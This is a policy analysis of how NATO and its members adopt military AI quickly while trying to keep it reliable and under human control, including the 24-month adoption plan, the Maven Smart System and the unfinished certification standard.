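# Military AI in alliances: fast adoption, assurance of reliability and human control

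## Background: what alliances are adopting and who is responsible for it

Military AI is software, mostly built with machine learning, that armed forces use to sort documents, analyse intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Many of the states now buying it belong to military alliances. The largest of these is the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), with 32 members in Europe and North America. Its members have promised to adopt AI quickly and to ensure that it is reliable and under human control.

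In NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), heads of state and government agreed to bring new technological products into their forces "in general" within 24 months of identifying a need. NATO (2026) repeated the commitment at its Ankara summit the following July. Its commitment to reliability and human control is older and has no numerical target. That commitment rests on six Principles of Responsible Use, which members adopted in 2021 with NATO's first AI strategy and kept when they revised it in 2024. In the revised strategy, NATO called it vital to use generative AI "as soon as possible" and also tied adoption to the principles.

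NATO's leaders have also made both promises themselves. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the command that modernises the alliance's forces, told reporters in November 2026 that if NATO slowed everything down it would certainly lose the war, according to Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre, va aussi*. The same month he called trust, including trust in AI agents and decision tools, "the most important thing", according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*. Mark Rutte, the secretary general, stressed in a speech on 23 November that people must keep control of the decisions they take with AI, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*.

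These promises can conflict before a system enters service, because testing takes time. The 2025 plan allows about 12 months for testing and integration together, and in it the members agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". The same passage still binds them to the principles, so it does not permit them to field unreliable weapons. Accepting procedural risks could nevertheless mean shorter tests, which usually produce less evidence, although having a test range ready on time can save months without weakening the tests. The promises can also conflict once the system is in use. Commanders want AI largely because it works faster than their staff do, and every minute that a person spends checking its output reduces that advantage.

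### Three kinds of military AI

The least dramatic kind of military AI does office work and analysis. Allied Command Transformation, Vandier's command, has developed AI FELIX, a digital assistant for repetitive staff work. In an interview published by the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a speaker said staff processed 100 to 200 incoming documents a day by hand. They uploaded each file to a repository, added metadata, worked out whether it contained a task and, where necessary, opened an entry in the tasking system.

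When such a tool fails, a letter may go to the wrong office or a summary may leave out an important line. A colleague can often notice and fix the mistake, but omissions are harder to spot, especially when there is too much text for anyone to read. Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that NATO's core institutions also use OpenAI's models for cyber defence, processing up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month. The same article describes a review in which two EU cyber security bodies used several companies' models to check 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them as real. This is a low rate of false alarms, but it does not measure how many flaws the models missed, which are a greater danger to a defender.

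A decision-support system gathers data, finds or ranks targets or proposes plans, and leaves the decision to a person. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought one, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Staff there can use Maven to combine intelligence, work on targeting, follow events on the battlefield and plan. The purchase, in March 2025, came only six months after the requirement was outlined, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Maven reached initial operating capability, the first stage of working use, in 2026. By the end of November everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it and all 32 NATO members had access, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*.

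The main concern here is that a person will accept a wrong answer from an AI system. Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) warn in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for NATO commanders, that AI systems can fail unpredictably in conditions their training data did not cover. They name misidentified targets as one possible consequence of AI's limitations. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. The two problems make each other worse, because an officer who has seen the software give correct answers for three weeks is less likely to notice a wrong one. An enemy can also cause errors. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but tampering with data or models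 has graver consequences once commanders depend on these systems to see and decide.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The usual example is the loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, traces munitions that select and strike on their own back to the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. Vandier described newer ones in Ukraine, with graphics processors on board: the crew describes a target and the munition finds it without human help, as Boursorama reported. (Finding a target isn't quite the same as engaging it. If a person still has to confirm the strike, the munition falls outside the definition.)

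When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, no person can catch the error before it strikes. The failures that matter are striking the wrong object, striking outside the intended area or time, and continuing after being ordered to stop.

A system's category depends much more on how a force sets it up than on its software. The same image recogniser could sort archive photographs, rank targets for an analyst or guide a munition. If it mistook a tractor for a rocket launcher, the archive would contain a wrong label, the analyst would lose a minute checking (if the analyst checked), and the munition might kill the driver. Using AI in a drone also doesn't by itself make the drone an autonomous weapon. NATO is considering drones for its eastern flank that AI would help to fly while human operators chose what to strike, according to Știrile ProTV's *Politico*, a Romanian account of Politico's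 reporting.

### Who answers for what

NATO has its own headquarters, military commands and agencies, which together make up the NATO Enterprise. NATO has very few permanent forces. When it launches an operation, members voluntarily contribute the troops.

NATO takes every decision by consensus, without a vote, both in the North Atlantic Council, its highest political body, and in the committees below it. An alliance text therefore contains only what all 32 governments could accept. Each government also keeps "complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions", according to NATO's description of the Council.

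Responsibility for military AI in an alliance depends largely on who the customer is. When NATO is the customer, as with Maven, its own bodies set the requirement, sign the contract and operate the system, and they answer to the Council. Far more often, the customer is a national defence ministry, which works under national law and answers to its own government. In the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, NATO's members acknowledged that they develop capabilities "almost entirely" at national level and that implementing the plan is up to them.

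The 2024 strategy follows the same division. For the NATO Enterprise, NATO aimed for a growing range of AI uses that adhere to the principles. For national forces, it aimed for "measurable steps" to integrate AI through the defence planning process, in which the alliance assigns capability targets to its members. The principles also cover national forces, because in 2021 the members committed to them for themselves as well as for NATO. But the members described the principles as a baseline and added that nothing in them supersedes existing national or international obligations. An alliance text thus binds the NATO Enterprise more tightly than national forces. A NATO agency that ignored the principles would be defying the governments that own it, while a national ministry would be breaking a political promise to other members, but quite possibly not its own country's law.

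Responsibility is harder to assign when several members fight together. Suppose one ally's munition strikes a target that another ally's sensors picked out, over a network that a coalition commander configured. Oktenli identifies three parties that could plausibly be responsible: the state whose platform struck, the state whose data cued the strike, and the commander whose settings fixed the threshold for engaging. By his account, nobody has designated one of them in advance. He grants that this is not yet a crisis. It would become one fastest between allies whose national rules differ on when a human must authorise an attack, and such differences already exist.

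National policies can also change while the alliance's shared strategies stay the same. NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, still lists the 2021 and 2024 strategies as current. Yet the United States has set aside many of the concerns behind them in favour of speed, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. If those weapons stop complying, a European ministry is still responsible for what its own forces do with them.

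The European Union and AUKUS also matter for military AI. The EU funds defence research. Unlike NATO, it can also take supranational decisions in certain sectors, according to Finland Abroad, the website of Finland's diplomatic missions. These decisions include laws that bind its members. AUKUS, a partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs joint trials of AI and autonomous systems.

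### The six principles in plain words

The Principles of Responsible Use cover every type of AI application. In its 2022 plan for autonomous systems NATO confirmed that they extend to those as well. Put plainly, the members committed themselves and NATO to the following:

- Lawfulness: whoever develops or uses the AI obeys national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply.
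- Responsibility and accountability: people apply appropriate judgement and care, and it is clear which humans answer for the outcome.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand the application to an appropriate degree and can trace its sources and methods, and NATO or a member has ways to verify and validate it.
- Reliability: the application has an explicit, well-defined use, and someone tests its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life.
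- Governability: people can interact with the system appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage it or switch it off when it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to keep unintended bias in the application and its data to a minimum.

The word "appropriate", or a form of it, appears in three of the six principles, and none of the six contains a number. None requires a person to approve each strike. They require that a human be responsible and that someone be able to intervene, which allows a good deal of autonomy. The reliability principle is the most concrete. It fits a narrow tool such as a vehicle detector well but a large language model less well, because staff can put such a model to a new use every day, and somebody then has to decide which of those uses count as well defined. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members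 from government, academia, business and civil society, is responsible for turning the principles into practice.

### Assurance, testing and the "loop"

Assurance means evidence and argument, open to scrutiny by others, that a system will perform as required in its intended use. The evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing means running the system and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging the results. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.

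A system can pass verification, which checks whether it meets its specification, and still fail validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. In a hypothetical case, a ministry specifies software that must flag 95% of rocket launchers and wrongly flag no more than 5% of other vehicles. The supplier meets both figures exactly, so the software passes verification. The army then uses it in a region with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers. It flags 19 of the launchers and 49 of the 980 other vehicles, so 72% of the 68 vehicles flagged on the analyst's screen are false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the analyst does next, which the specification doesn't cover. The 95% and 5% figures also hold only for the operating conditions of the test, meaning the terrain, weather, sensors, opponents and tasks for which someone has shown that the system works, and snow or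 a new kind of camouflage net could change both.

Human oversight means people approving, supervising, stopping or answering for what an AI system does. Military writers often use three labels for it. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person to approve each action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts after activation without anyone approving or supervising.

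These labels describe where a person sits in the sequence. They leave out how much time the person has, what the person can see apart from the machine's own output, and whether a superior would back a refusal, so they reveal little about how well the person can judge. An officer who must clear 120 proposed targets in an hour is in the loop, with 30 seconds for each. An officer supervising a single gun over an empty stretch of sea, with ten minutes' warning and a stop button, has far better control despite being only on the loop. Even out of the loop, a commander can exercise real judgement by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target with care, provided nothing on the ground changes after launch. Allies dispute whether any of this amounts to "meaningful human control".

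A shortage of people will strain the arrangement further. According to Știrile ProTV, Major Ben Schiff, a US Army officer who works on the data system for the eastern flank, said that people should decide what a drone does without having to fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". The number of people who can approve strikes is also limited. If an army automates flying because it is short of pilots, each remaining operator will make decisions for more drones and have less time for each decision.

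## How NATO speeds up adoption, and the case for speed

### The 24-month timetable

The Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025 covers all new military technology under the term "new technological products" and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Software that picks out targets therefore gets the same deadlines as a new radio or battery.

The 24 months begin when a member identifies a need. Officials have about 3 months for market research to find out who makes something suitable. Once they have found potential solutions, they have about 12 months to complete both TEVV and integration. That leaves about 9 months to find the money, run a competition, and negotiate and sign a contract. A ministry can save some time by negotiating while it tests, but it loses that time if a bad test means sending the product back to its maker.

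Two years would be very fast for European defence ministries. Vandier put their acquisition cycles at 10 to 15 years in an April 2026 essay, according to El Español's *La historia no espera* (2026).

The 24-month deadline is flexible, however. NATO's members qualified each of the three figures with "in general", and a footnote lets the 24 months vary with a product's technical maturity and nature. The plan is also inconsistent about what a member should have done by month 24. Its main objective is for the member to have acquired and integrated the product, but its chapter on procurement requires only that the member has acquired it and begun to integrate it. The difference is large for AI, because a ministry can own a licence for months before the software has access to the sensors and databases that make it useful. Each government also carries out the plan itself, and the members set no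 penalty for missing the deadline and no duty to report it.

A NATO official told UK Defence Journal that the 24-month target was realistic and, for some products, too slow, since forces can buy commercial off-the-shelf products within six to nine months. He expected quantum technologies to take longer. He said "empirical data" supported the target, though he cited none in the published interview. He was more guarded about AI, saying that integration was progressing "case by case", depending on how much risk people would tolerate and how mature the system was.

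Some of the plan's methods would speed up purchasing without changing the tests. For example, a member may buy a product without holding a competition if another member's innovation agency has already chosen it in one. Another method does affect assurance. Members want to move away from writing a full specification and holding the supplier to it. Instead, a ministry would describe a problem, try out what firms offer and improve it in rounds. This suits software well, but the ministry may not have a complete specification to verify the system against until late in the process. Someone still has to write down what counts as good enough before the final tests, so that the testers have a standard to test against.

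### Which risks the members accepted

The members did not define the "acquisition and procedural risks" that they agreed to accept. On an ordinary reading, an acquisition risk is that a ministry spends money on a product that never works, or on a start-up that goes bankrupt. A procedural risk is that officials skip or shorten a step and an auditor or a losing bidder objects. In either case, the ministry loses money and time, and an official may lose a job. Operational risk, by contrast, is the risk that a system fails after it has entered service, which may kill soldiers or civilians.

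The members probably did not intend to accept more operational risk. They accepted only "some" acquisition and procedural risks, spoke of taking more risk "at early stages", and devoted a chapter to reducing the risks of new products through tests in realistic conditions. The official who spoke to UK Defence Journal said, "Shortening is not about putting risky technology in the hands of war fighters." He argued that forces should adopt proven commercial technology where they could. That works better for radios than for AI models, because a model's success on civilian photographs is little evidence that it can identify camouflaged vehicles.

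The plan guarantees less than the official promised. It does not mention operational risk by name or require ministries to keep a product out of service until it has passed its tests. The members wanted to "fail fast" in the early stages but did not define where those stages end, and an approach that is sensible in a trial would be disastrous at a border post. Testing is also a procedure, so a procedural risk can create an operational one. If an official drops the winter trials of an image recogniser to meet the deadline, the crew who use it in January bear the operational risk.

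Task Force X further blurs the line between trials and operations. Members add new technology that they consider mature to units already deployed, to help detect and deter hostile activity. The trials therefore take place during operations, so a failure in a trial could also be an operational failure.

At the end of the passage on embracing risk, NATO's members promised in one sentence to adopt new products in accordance with the alliance's values and norms, international law and the Principles of Responsible Use. The condition is in the right place, but the members gave nobody the job of checking it and did not specify what evidence a ministry needs before it fields a product. An official can easily see whether a purchase has missed the 24-month target, but needs judgement and a good deal of test data to tell whether it meets the reliability principle. Under pressure, people tend to prioritise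 the target that is easier to measure.

### What the Ankara summit added

At their Ankara summit in July 2026 the allies issued two more texts. The longer one, the Innovation Scale-Up Package, aims to get new products made in larger numbers. Many firms with new military products are small and own no factory, so a ministry that buys quickly may still get only a handful of units. The allies repeated the 24-month commitment and its footnote, and said they would aim to raise the share of new technological products in their forces. They called on banks, pension funds and other investors to invest significantly more of their capital in such firms over the next three years. They also set up the NATO Engine, a network through which a firm can hire space in someone else's factory. NATO lists the factories but takes no part in the contracts, and the firms themselves must comply with the regulations.

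Assurance appears in the package mainly as a step towards a sale. Members will link trials to preselected contracting routes so that they can buy "tested solutions" rapidly. They will also help firms through "certification and accreditation pathways". The package contains nothing on human control or the Principles of Responsible Use.

Choosing the contracting route before the trial could save a small firm from running out of money between a successful demonstration and its first order. But the officials who judge the trial then also know that a purchase depends on their decision. Mass production makes a wrong decision more serious, because a flaw in recognition software that would affect one brigade if it were in 50 drones would affect the whole army if it were in 50,000.

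In the other text, the summit declaration, NATO (2026) announced that its members were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". A warfighting cloud is a shared computing network on which different forces can store and process their data. The leaders did not mention testing, reliability or human control. That proves little, because the declaration has only six paragraphs and the 2024 AI strategy remained in force. Still, the only adjective they used for the models, "powerful", describes capability rather than reliability.

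A shared cloud needs shared software, which a government can examine properly only if the owner allows it. *NATO’s digital arsenal* (2026), from the European think tank ECFR, gives the example of the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones of different makes. The software is nominally open source, but developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR that they had not received the source code for substantial parts of it. A government that adopted it as it stands could test how its drones behaved but could not verify everything the software enables on them. Two manufacturers is a small sample, and ECFR's analyst wants Europe to build its own architecture if the United States won't open this one. But any supplier who withheld the code would create the same difficulty.

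### The case for speed

In Ukraine, a weapon can go out of date before a NATO ministry would have finished its market research. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American think tank CNA, estimated that both sides were developing new drones and new defences against them every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, another think tank. At that rate, a ministry following NATO's 24-month timetable would see between 8 and 52 rounds of change between defining its need and fielding a system to meet it. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) similarly reports that development in Ukraine that would typically take years has taken weeks or even days.

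Russia adapts at a similar pace. *From Shahed to Geran*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, follows the development of the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian one-way attack drone. In a cycle that takes weeks, the Russians try out improvised modifications in combat, standardise and mass-produce the ones that work, and quickly drop the others.

AI is part of this race partly because of jamming. The enemy can stop a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but a drone that navigates itself keeps flying. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz (2026) lists greater autonomy, longer-range systems and success in the Black Sea among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains.

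ECFR's analyst thinks that commentators give drones too much credit and Delta, Ukraine's command-and-control software, too little. A comparison with Link 16, a NATO standard for sharing battlefield data, helps explain why. Link 16 was designed for the computing power of the 1990s, so a radar using it shares only confirmed targets and discards the echoes it cannot identify. Delta combines raw data from radars, drones and intercepted signals. Faint echoes that armies without such software still discard can together reveal a target that no single sensor would have detected.

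Vandier has argued for faster adoption for almost two years. "If you do not adapt at speed and at scale, you die," he said in February 2025, according to Defense News' *Survival of the quickest* (2025). A year later he argued that speed also helps prevent wars. He warned that if Russia saw NATO lagging, it might miscalculate as it did when it launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Defense One's *NATO innovation chief* (2026).

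In his April essay he added that money would not solve the problem. He wrote that Ukraine had suspended rules to speed up its industry, while Europe kept accreditation systems suited to a much slower threat. He called AI a Darwinian test of survival. By November he was "100%" sure that an alliance that slowed everything down would lose, Boursorama reported.

The argument for speed is most persuasive when it compares a new system with the one soldiers have now, because a perfect system isn't available. Suppose an air-defence unit's existing equipment stops 60% of attacking drones. A new AI system stops 75% in short trials, but nobody has tried it in fog. If 1,000 drones attack each month, then during each month of fog tests the unit would miss 150 drones that the new system might have stopped. The tests would have to reveal a serious flaw to justify that delay.

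The case for adopting AI quickly in office work barely depends on wartime need. Vandier said that writing a large-scale scenario, even for a small exercise, takes 60 people 18 months, and he wanted to do it in under two months with half the people. That would cut the work from 1,080 person-months to fewer than 60. If a language model invents an implausible bridge for the scenario, a planner can delete it.

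### The reply

The air-defence example assumes a war. A NATO unit at peace faces almost no attacking drones, so if it spends a month testing the new system in fog, it loses only some readiness and whatever deterrence the system would have added. Nobody knows how long the peace will last, but that is a much stronger reason to begin testing early and pay for more test ranges than to test less.

A more serious objection is that the fast cycle in Ukraine is also a cycle of testing. When Russian units try a modified drone in combat, they learn within days whether it got through, and they discard it if it didn't. An army at peace that copies the pace gets none of that evidence. It would field its first version after short trials and could be wrong about it for years, until war came. Vandier's own examples of allied speed are experiments. Defense One reported that members fielded more than 70 autonomous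 systems in just under three weeks at one in Portugal in 2024, and that a later edition included more than 276 uncrewed systems. Taking part in an experiment is far short of entering service, but such experiments can give a peacetime army some of the missing evidence.

Combat is also a biased test. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that appeared to choose targets independently in combat. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found no components through which an operator could control them, and enough onboard computing power to run software for perception and decisions. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept refining its use despite civilian casualties. A force that wants only to hit the enemy can improve quickly this way, because it learns from every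 hit and miss. NATO's members have also promised to obey the law of armed conflict, which obliges them to distinguish civilians from fighters, but combat shows whether they are doing so only if somebody counts the wrong targets.

Deterrence can also be an argument against speed. The Atlantic Council, in a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, found that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error, misperception and miscalculation. Moving faster might keep Russia from misjudging NATO, but it could also lead NATO to misjudge Russia because nobody had time to question a bad AI output. The study is based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, so it shows that this could happen but not how often.

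It is also unclear whether testing causes most of the delay. In his April essay, Vandier complained of endless specifications, closed software architectures, data in separate compartments and slow accreditation. Only accreditation is a safeguard that faster adoption might weaken, and members could fix the other problems without shortening any trials. Shorter tests would also not fix the problem he described to journalists in November, when he said that the alliance already had the technology but lacked the ability to share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*.

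The case for speed still holds, but more narrowly. It is strong for drones, jammers and the models that guide them, because an enemy adapts to each version and old ones soon stop working. It is weaker for headquarters software, which an enemy has fewer chances to study. It is also mostly a case for changing systems quickly once they are in use, as CSIS argues about the Geran, whereas NATO's 24 months cover only the time to the first version. An army that followed Ukraine's example would need to retest every few weeks, which is harder than testing once in a year.

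### One purchase: the Maven Smart System

NCIA describes its purchase of the Maven Smart System, software for headquarters, as one of the quickest in NATO's history. The agency signed the contract on 25 March 2025, six months after the requirement took shape and three months before NATO's leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan. Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. The whole process took about 21 months, which would have met the plan's deadline. NATO saved time before the signature, as market research and contracting took half of the 12 months that the plan allows. The work after the contract took almost 15 months, longer than the 12 months that the plan allows for testing and integration.

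The contract came quickly partly because no other supplier competed for it. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reported that the allies had agreed to buy from a single supplier. A representative of SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, told Rozouvan that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO nations. American commands around the world also used it heavily, according to *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (Breaking Defense, 2025). This is decent evidence that the software runs and that staff find it useful. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because users seldom learn of targets the software missed, and because NATO runs its own version on its own data. Without a competition, NATO also had less opportunity to try rival products on the same task and compare their errors.

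Use and testing then overlapped. NCIA expected staff to start work with Maven within 30 days of its announcement in April 2025. An official told Rozouvan that NATO planned to demonstrate the system that spring at an annual exercise where allies check whether their systems work together, but would not officially test it there for technical reasons. Later that year staff used it in the exercise Steadfast Duel, which the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) called a crucial step towards full operational capability.

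By March 2026 Maven was running at SHAPE and at the joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and the joint command in Norfolk was to follow in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He also urged care over how the system moved data in and out (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end*). Three months later NATO declared the system fully capable.

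SHAPE's announcement, in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), gives the best public account of what NATO had checked by then. The NATO Security Accreditation Board had granted full security accreditation, permission to run the software on a classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs Task Force Maven, the team behind the system at SHAPE, took this as authorisation to operate it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". He was right as far as network security goes, but accreditation does not by itself show that the AI's output is accurate, for example that it can tell a school bus from a troop carrier.

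NCIA had also confirmed, in a letter to SHAPE dated 26 June, that Maven met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. This claim is broader than accreditation and may well cover accuracy, but the announcement does not list the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them set a maximum error rate. NCIA both bought the system and judged whether it met the requirements, and the announcement mentions no independent assessor.

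SHAPE published no figures on the AI's accuracy, such as the share of targets found, the rate of false alarms, or a comparison with staff working unaided. It reported that NATO had tested the platform "extensively" over the previous year, including in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. The Joint Warfare Centre's commander singled out two functions used in that exercise, automated scripting and the responses of the opposing forces. These help to run an exercise, but they are not evidence of how well Maven picks out a real launcher. NATO has a fair reason to keep detailed error rates secret, since an enemy could use them to hide. But it could disclose who ran the accuracy tests, on which functions, and whether the system met a threshold fixed in advance, without revealing where the system is weak.

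Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, publicly described one safeguard in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. A country can supply an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Staff can then tag the image's data so that the image doesn't appear in the targeting part of the system, where an officer might otherwise use it by mistake. An inspector could check this quite easily by tagging some images and looking for them there. The tag only controls where an image can be used and doesn't stop the software from misreading images it is allowed to use.

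The system NATO approved in June also keeps changing. During 2025 the task force built and deployed more than 50 applications within Maven (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The platform can run any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and NATO plans to add more. Lubecke said the team reached milestones in days or weeks where older programmes took years. David recommended getting into the field and "just breaking things and playing with things and connecting things". NATO controls all the updates, so it can require a new accuracy test before each one. At the time of AFCEA's interview, the task force had eight people for more than 10,000 users and planned to double its staff in the following months.

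## What NATO requires as assurance, and what it leaves open

NATO has already promised the repeated testing that Maven's updates would need. Its 2021 reliability principle makes an AI application's safety, security and robustness "subject to testing and assurance" throughout its life. To decide whether the next update may go live, a project manager also needs to know which tests to run, what score is good enough, who must agree and what happens if the score is too low. NATO set out in 2022 to write rules for responsible AI projects, but so far it has made very little of the result public.

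### The promises of 2021

Besides setting out the six principles, the 2021 strategy commits NATO to carrying out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. It also says that NATO and its members should develop security certification requirements for AI, including audits that stress-test a system against interference.

The risk assessment is the closest thing in the strategy to a test that a system must pass, because NATO is responsible for carrying it out before deployment. But it covers only systems that NATO itself deploys. The published strategy sets no limit on acceptable risk and has no rule on who may go ahead despite a bad result.

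The reliability principle also covers national forces, but it requires only that systems be "subject to testing", without setting a result they must achieve. A detector that misses half the rocket launchers in a trial meets that wording as well as one that finds them all. The members added that testing would include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". Armed forces have long had such procedures for aircraft and ammunition, but software that learns from data was much newer to them. The words "and/or" also let a member rely entirely on whatever national procedures it already had.

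### How the review board works

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. NATO announced that the board's first task was to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI, with quality controls and measures to reduce risk. Each NATO member country nominates one person to the board. The representatives who began work on the standard included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts.

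For NATO's own systems, the board relies on periodic self-assessments, in which the leader of each AI project records how well the project adheres to the six principles. Once the board has issued the certification standard, the NATO bodies concerned must also ensure compliance with it. The board writes the tools, gives guidance and shares what it learns with the members. NATO's published description of the board's functions gives it no power to inspect a system, reject a self-assessment or stop a project. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has said that the board sets limits as well as giving guidance, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, but the published description contains no specific limits.

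Self-assessment is useful because the people who run a project often know its weak points better than a visiting inspector would, and a question about how they would switch the system off may make them think about it for the first time. The U.S. Department of War offers its own teams a similar tool, the AI Assurance Toolkit, which it calls a "self-evaluation resource". But a project owner with a deadline wants a favorable result. Assurance has to be open to someone else's scrutiny, and the description doesn't make clear who, if anyone, reads the completed forms and checks them against the test data.

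The certification standard was to be a process standard, which governs how people work but doesn't set how well the product must perform. Such a standard might require a team to record where its training images came from, test the model on images not used in training, and have a named officer sign the results. Two teams could follow every step and earn the same certificate even if one team's detector finds 95% of launchers and the other's finds 60%. NATO had a sensible reason to choose this form, since no single accuracy figure could suit both a document sorter and a munition. Somebody else therefore has to set the figure for each use, and the board's published functions don't include making sure that anybody does.

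The board's tools are optional for national forces. Even a strict standard would therefore bind NATO's own systems, such as Maven and AI FELIX, but leave out almost every armed drone and munition in the alliance, because members buy those themselves. Autonomous munitions, whose mistakes do the most harm, are among the military AI systems the board has the least influence over.

NATO also instructs the board that its outputs must not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This is reasonable, since a 200-page form for a translation tool would be such a barrier, but it is hard to decide which barriers are necessary. A winter trial that delays a target recogniser by four months may look unnecessary to the project's owner until the system has to work in snow. NATO included risk reduction and safer systems among the board's aims, but gave it no equally direct instruction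 to keep unreliable systems out of service.

### What became of the certification standard

The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard, which NATO (2023) said was due by the end of that year. The standard was meant to translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. Companies and institutions across the alliance would use it to make sure new projects were in line with international law and NATO's values.

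NATO does not appear to have published the standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), a web page last updated on 9 November, lists the February 2023 meeting but no finished standard. A list of AI news from NATO's library also records the start of the work but not its completion, though the list's latest entry is from July 2024.

The board may still have finished the standard and kept it internal. NATO has other unpublished material on responsible AI. In late 2024 Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that his team and NATO had developed a version of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist, and matched it to NATO's principles. He later added that the NATO version wasn't publicly available, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*.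 A checklist provides much weaker assurance than a certificate, however, because a project owner can complete it without anyone else's approval.

The same goes for the 2024 AI strategy. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO released an official summary with few details when members adopted the strategy, but withheld the full document. The full text could contain deadlines or thresholds that the summary lacks. NATO also sometimes publishes late. Defence ministers endorsed its strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite networks in June 2026, and a public summary followed only in November, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO accelerates adoption of 5G, 6G to counter cyber and hybrid threats* (2026). A delay of a few months is therefore weak evidence that a document doesn't exist. The certification standard is now almost three years overdue,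 which is harder to explain by slow publishing.

Remarks by NATO officials are better evidence than a document's absence from a website, because officials can read the internal documents. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides from NATO headquarters, Nguyen (2024) listed the alliance's policy milestones five months after the standard was due and included no finished standard. She also listed technology "outpacing the development of rules and standards" among the main challenges.

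Two years later Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, described some basic questions as still open. Sharing AI-processed intelligence means asking "whose model to use on what training data", with what documented assumptions and "with what confidence threshold", he said in Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). Lynch was asking companies to help NATO update its rules for sharing commercial intelligence, so his remarks don't cover every use of AI. But he would very probably have known if NATO had a common confidence threshold for such intelligence.

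Staff with the right clearance could still follow an internal standard, and inspectors could enforce it. But it could hardly help industry or build trust among the general public, two of the purposes NATO announced for it in 2023. A start-up, for example, can't design its product to meet a standard it isn't allowed to read.

### The strategies of 2024 and 2026

Breaking Defense found the passages on testing in the 2024 strategy "much more detailed and directive" than those of 2021, and in one respect they are. In 2021 the members wrote that national test centres "could" support NATO's plans for AI, while in 2024 they wrote that NATO's testing arrangements "will" use the network of centres it had since set up. They also wrote that test facilities need to be able to determine whether forces can use an application safely and in accordance with the principles, which covers all six. In 2021 they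 had explicitly promised testing only under reliability. But the 2024 passages don't specify who must use the facilities, so a country could build a test range and never test its munitions there.

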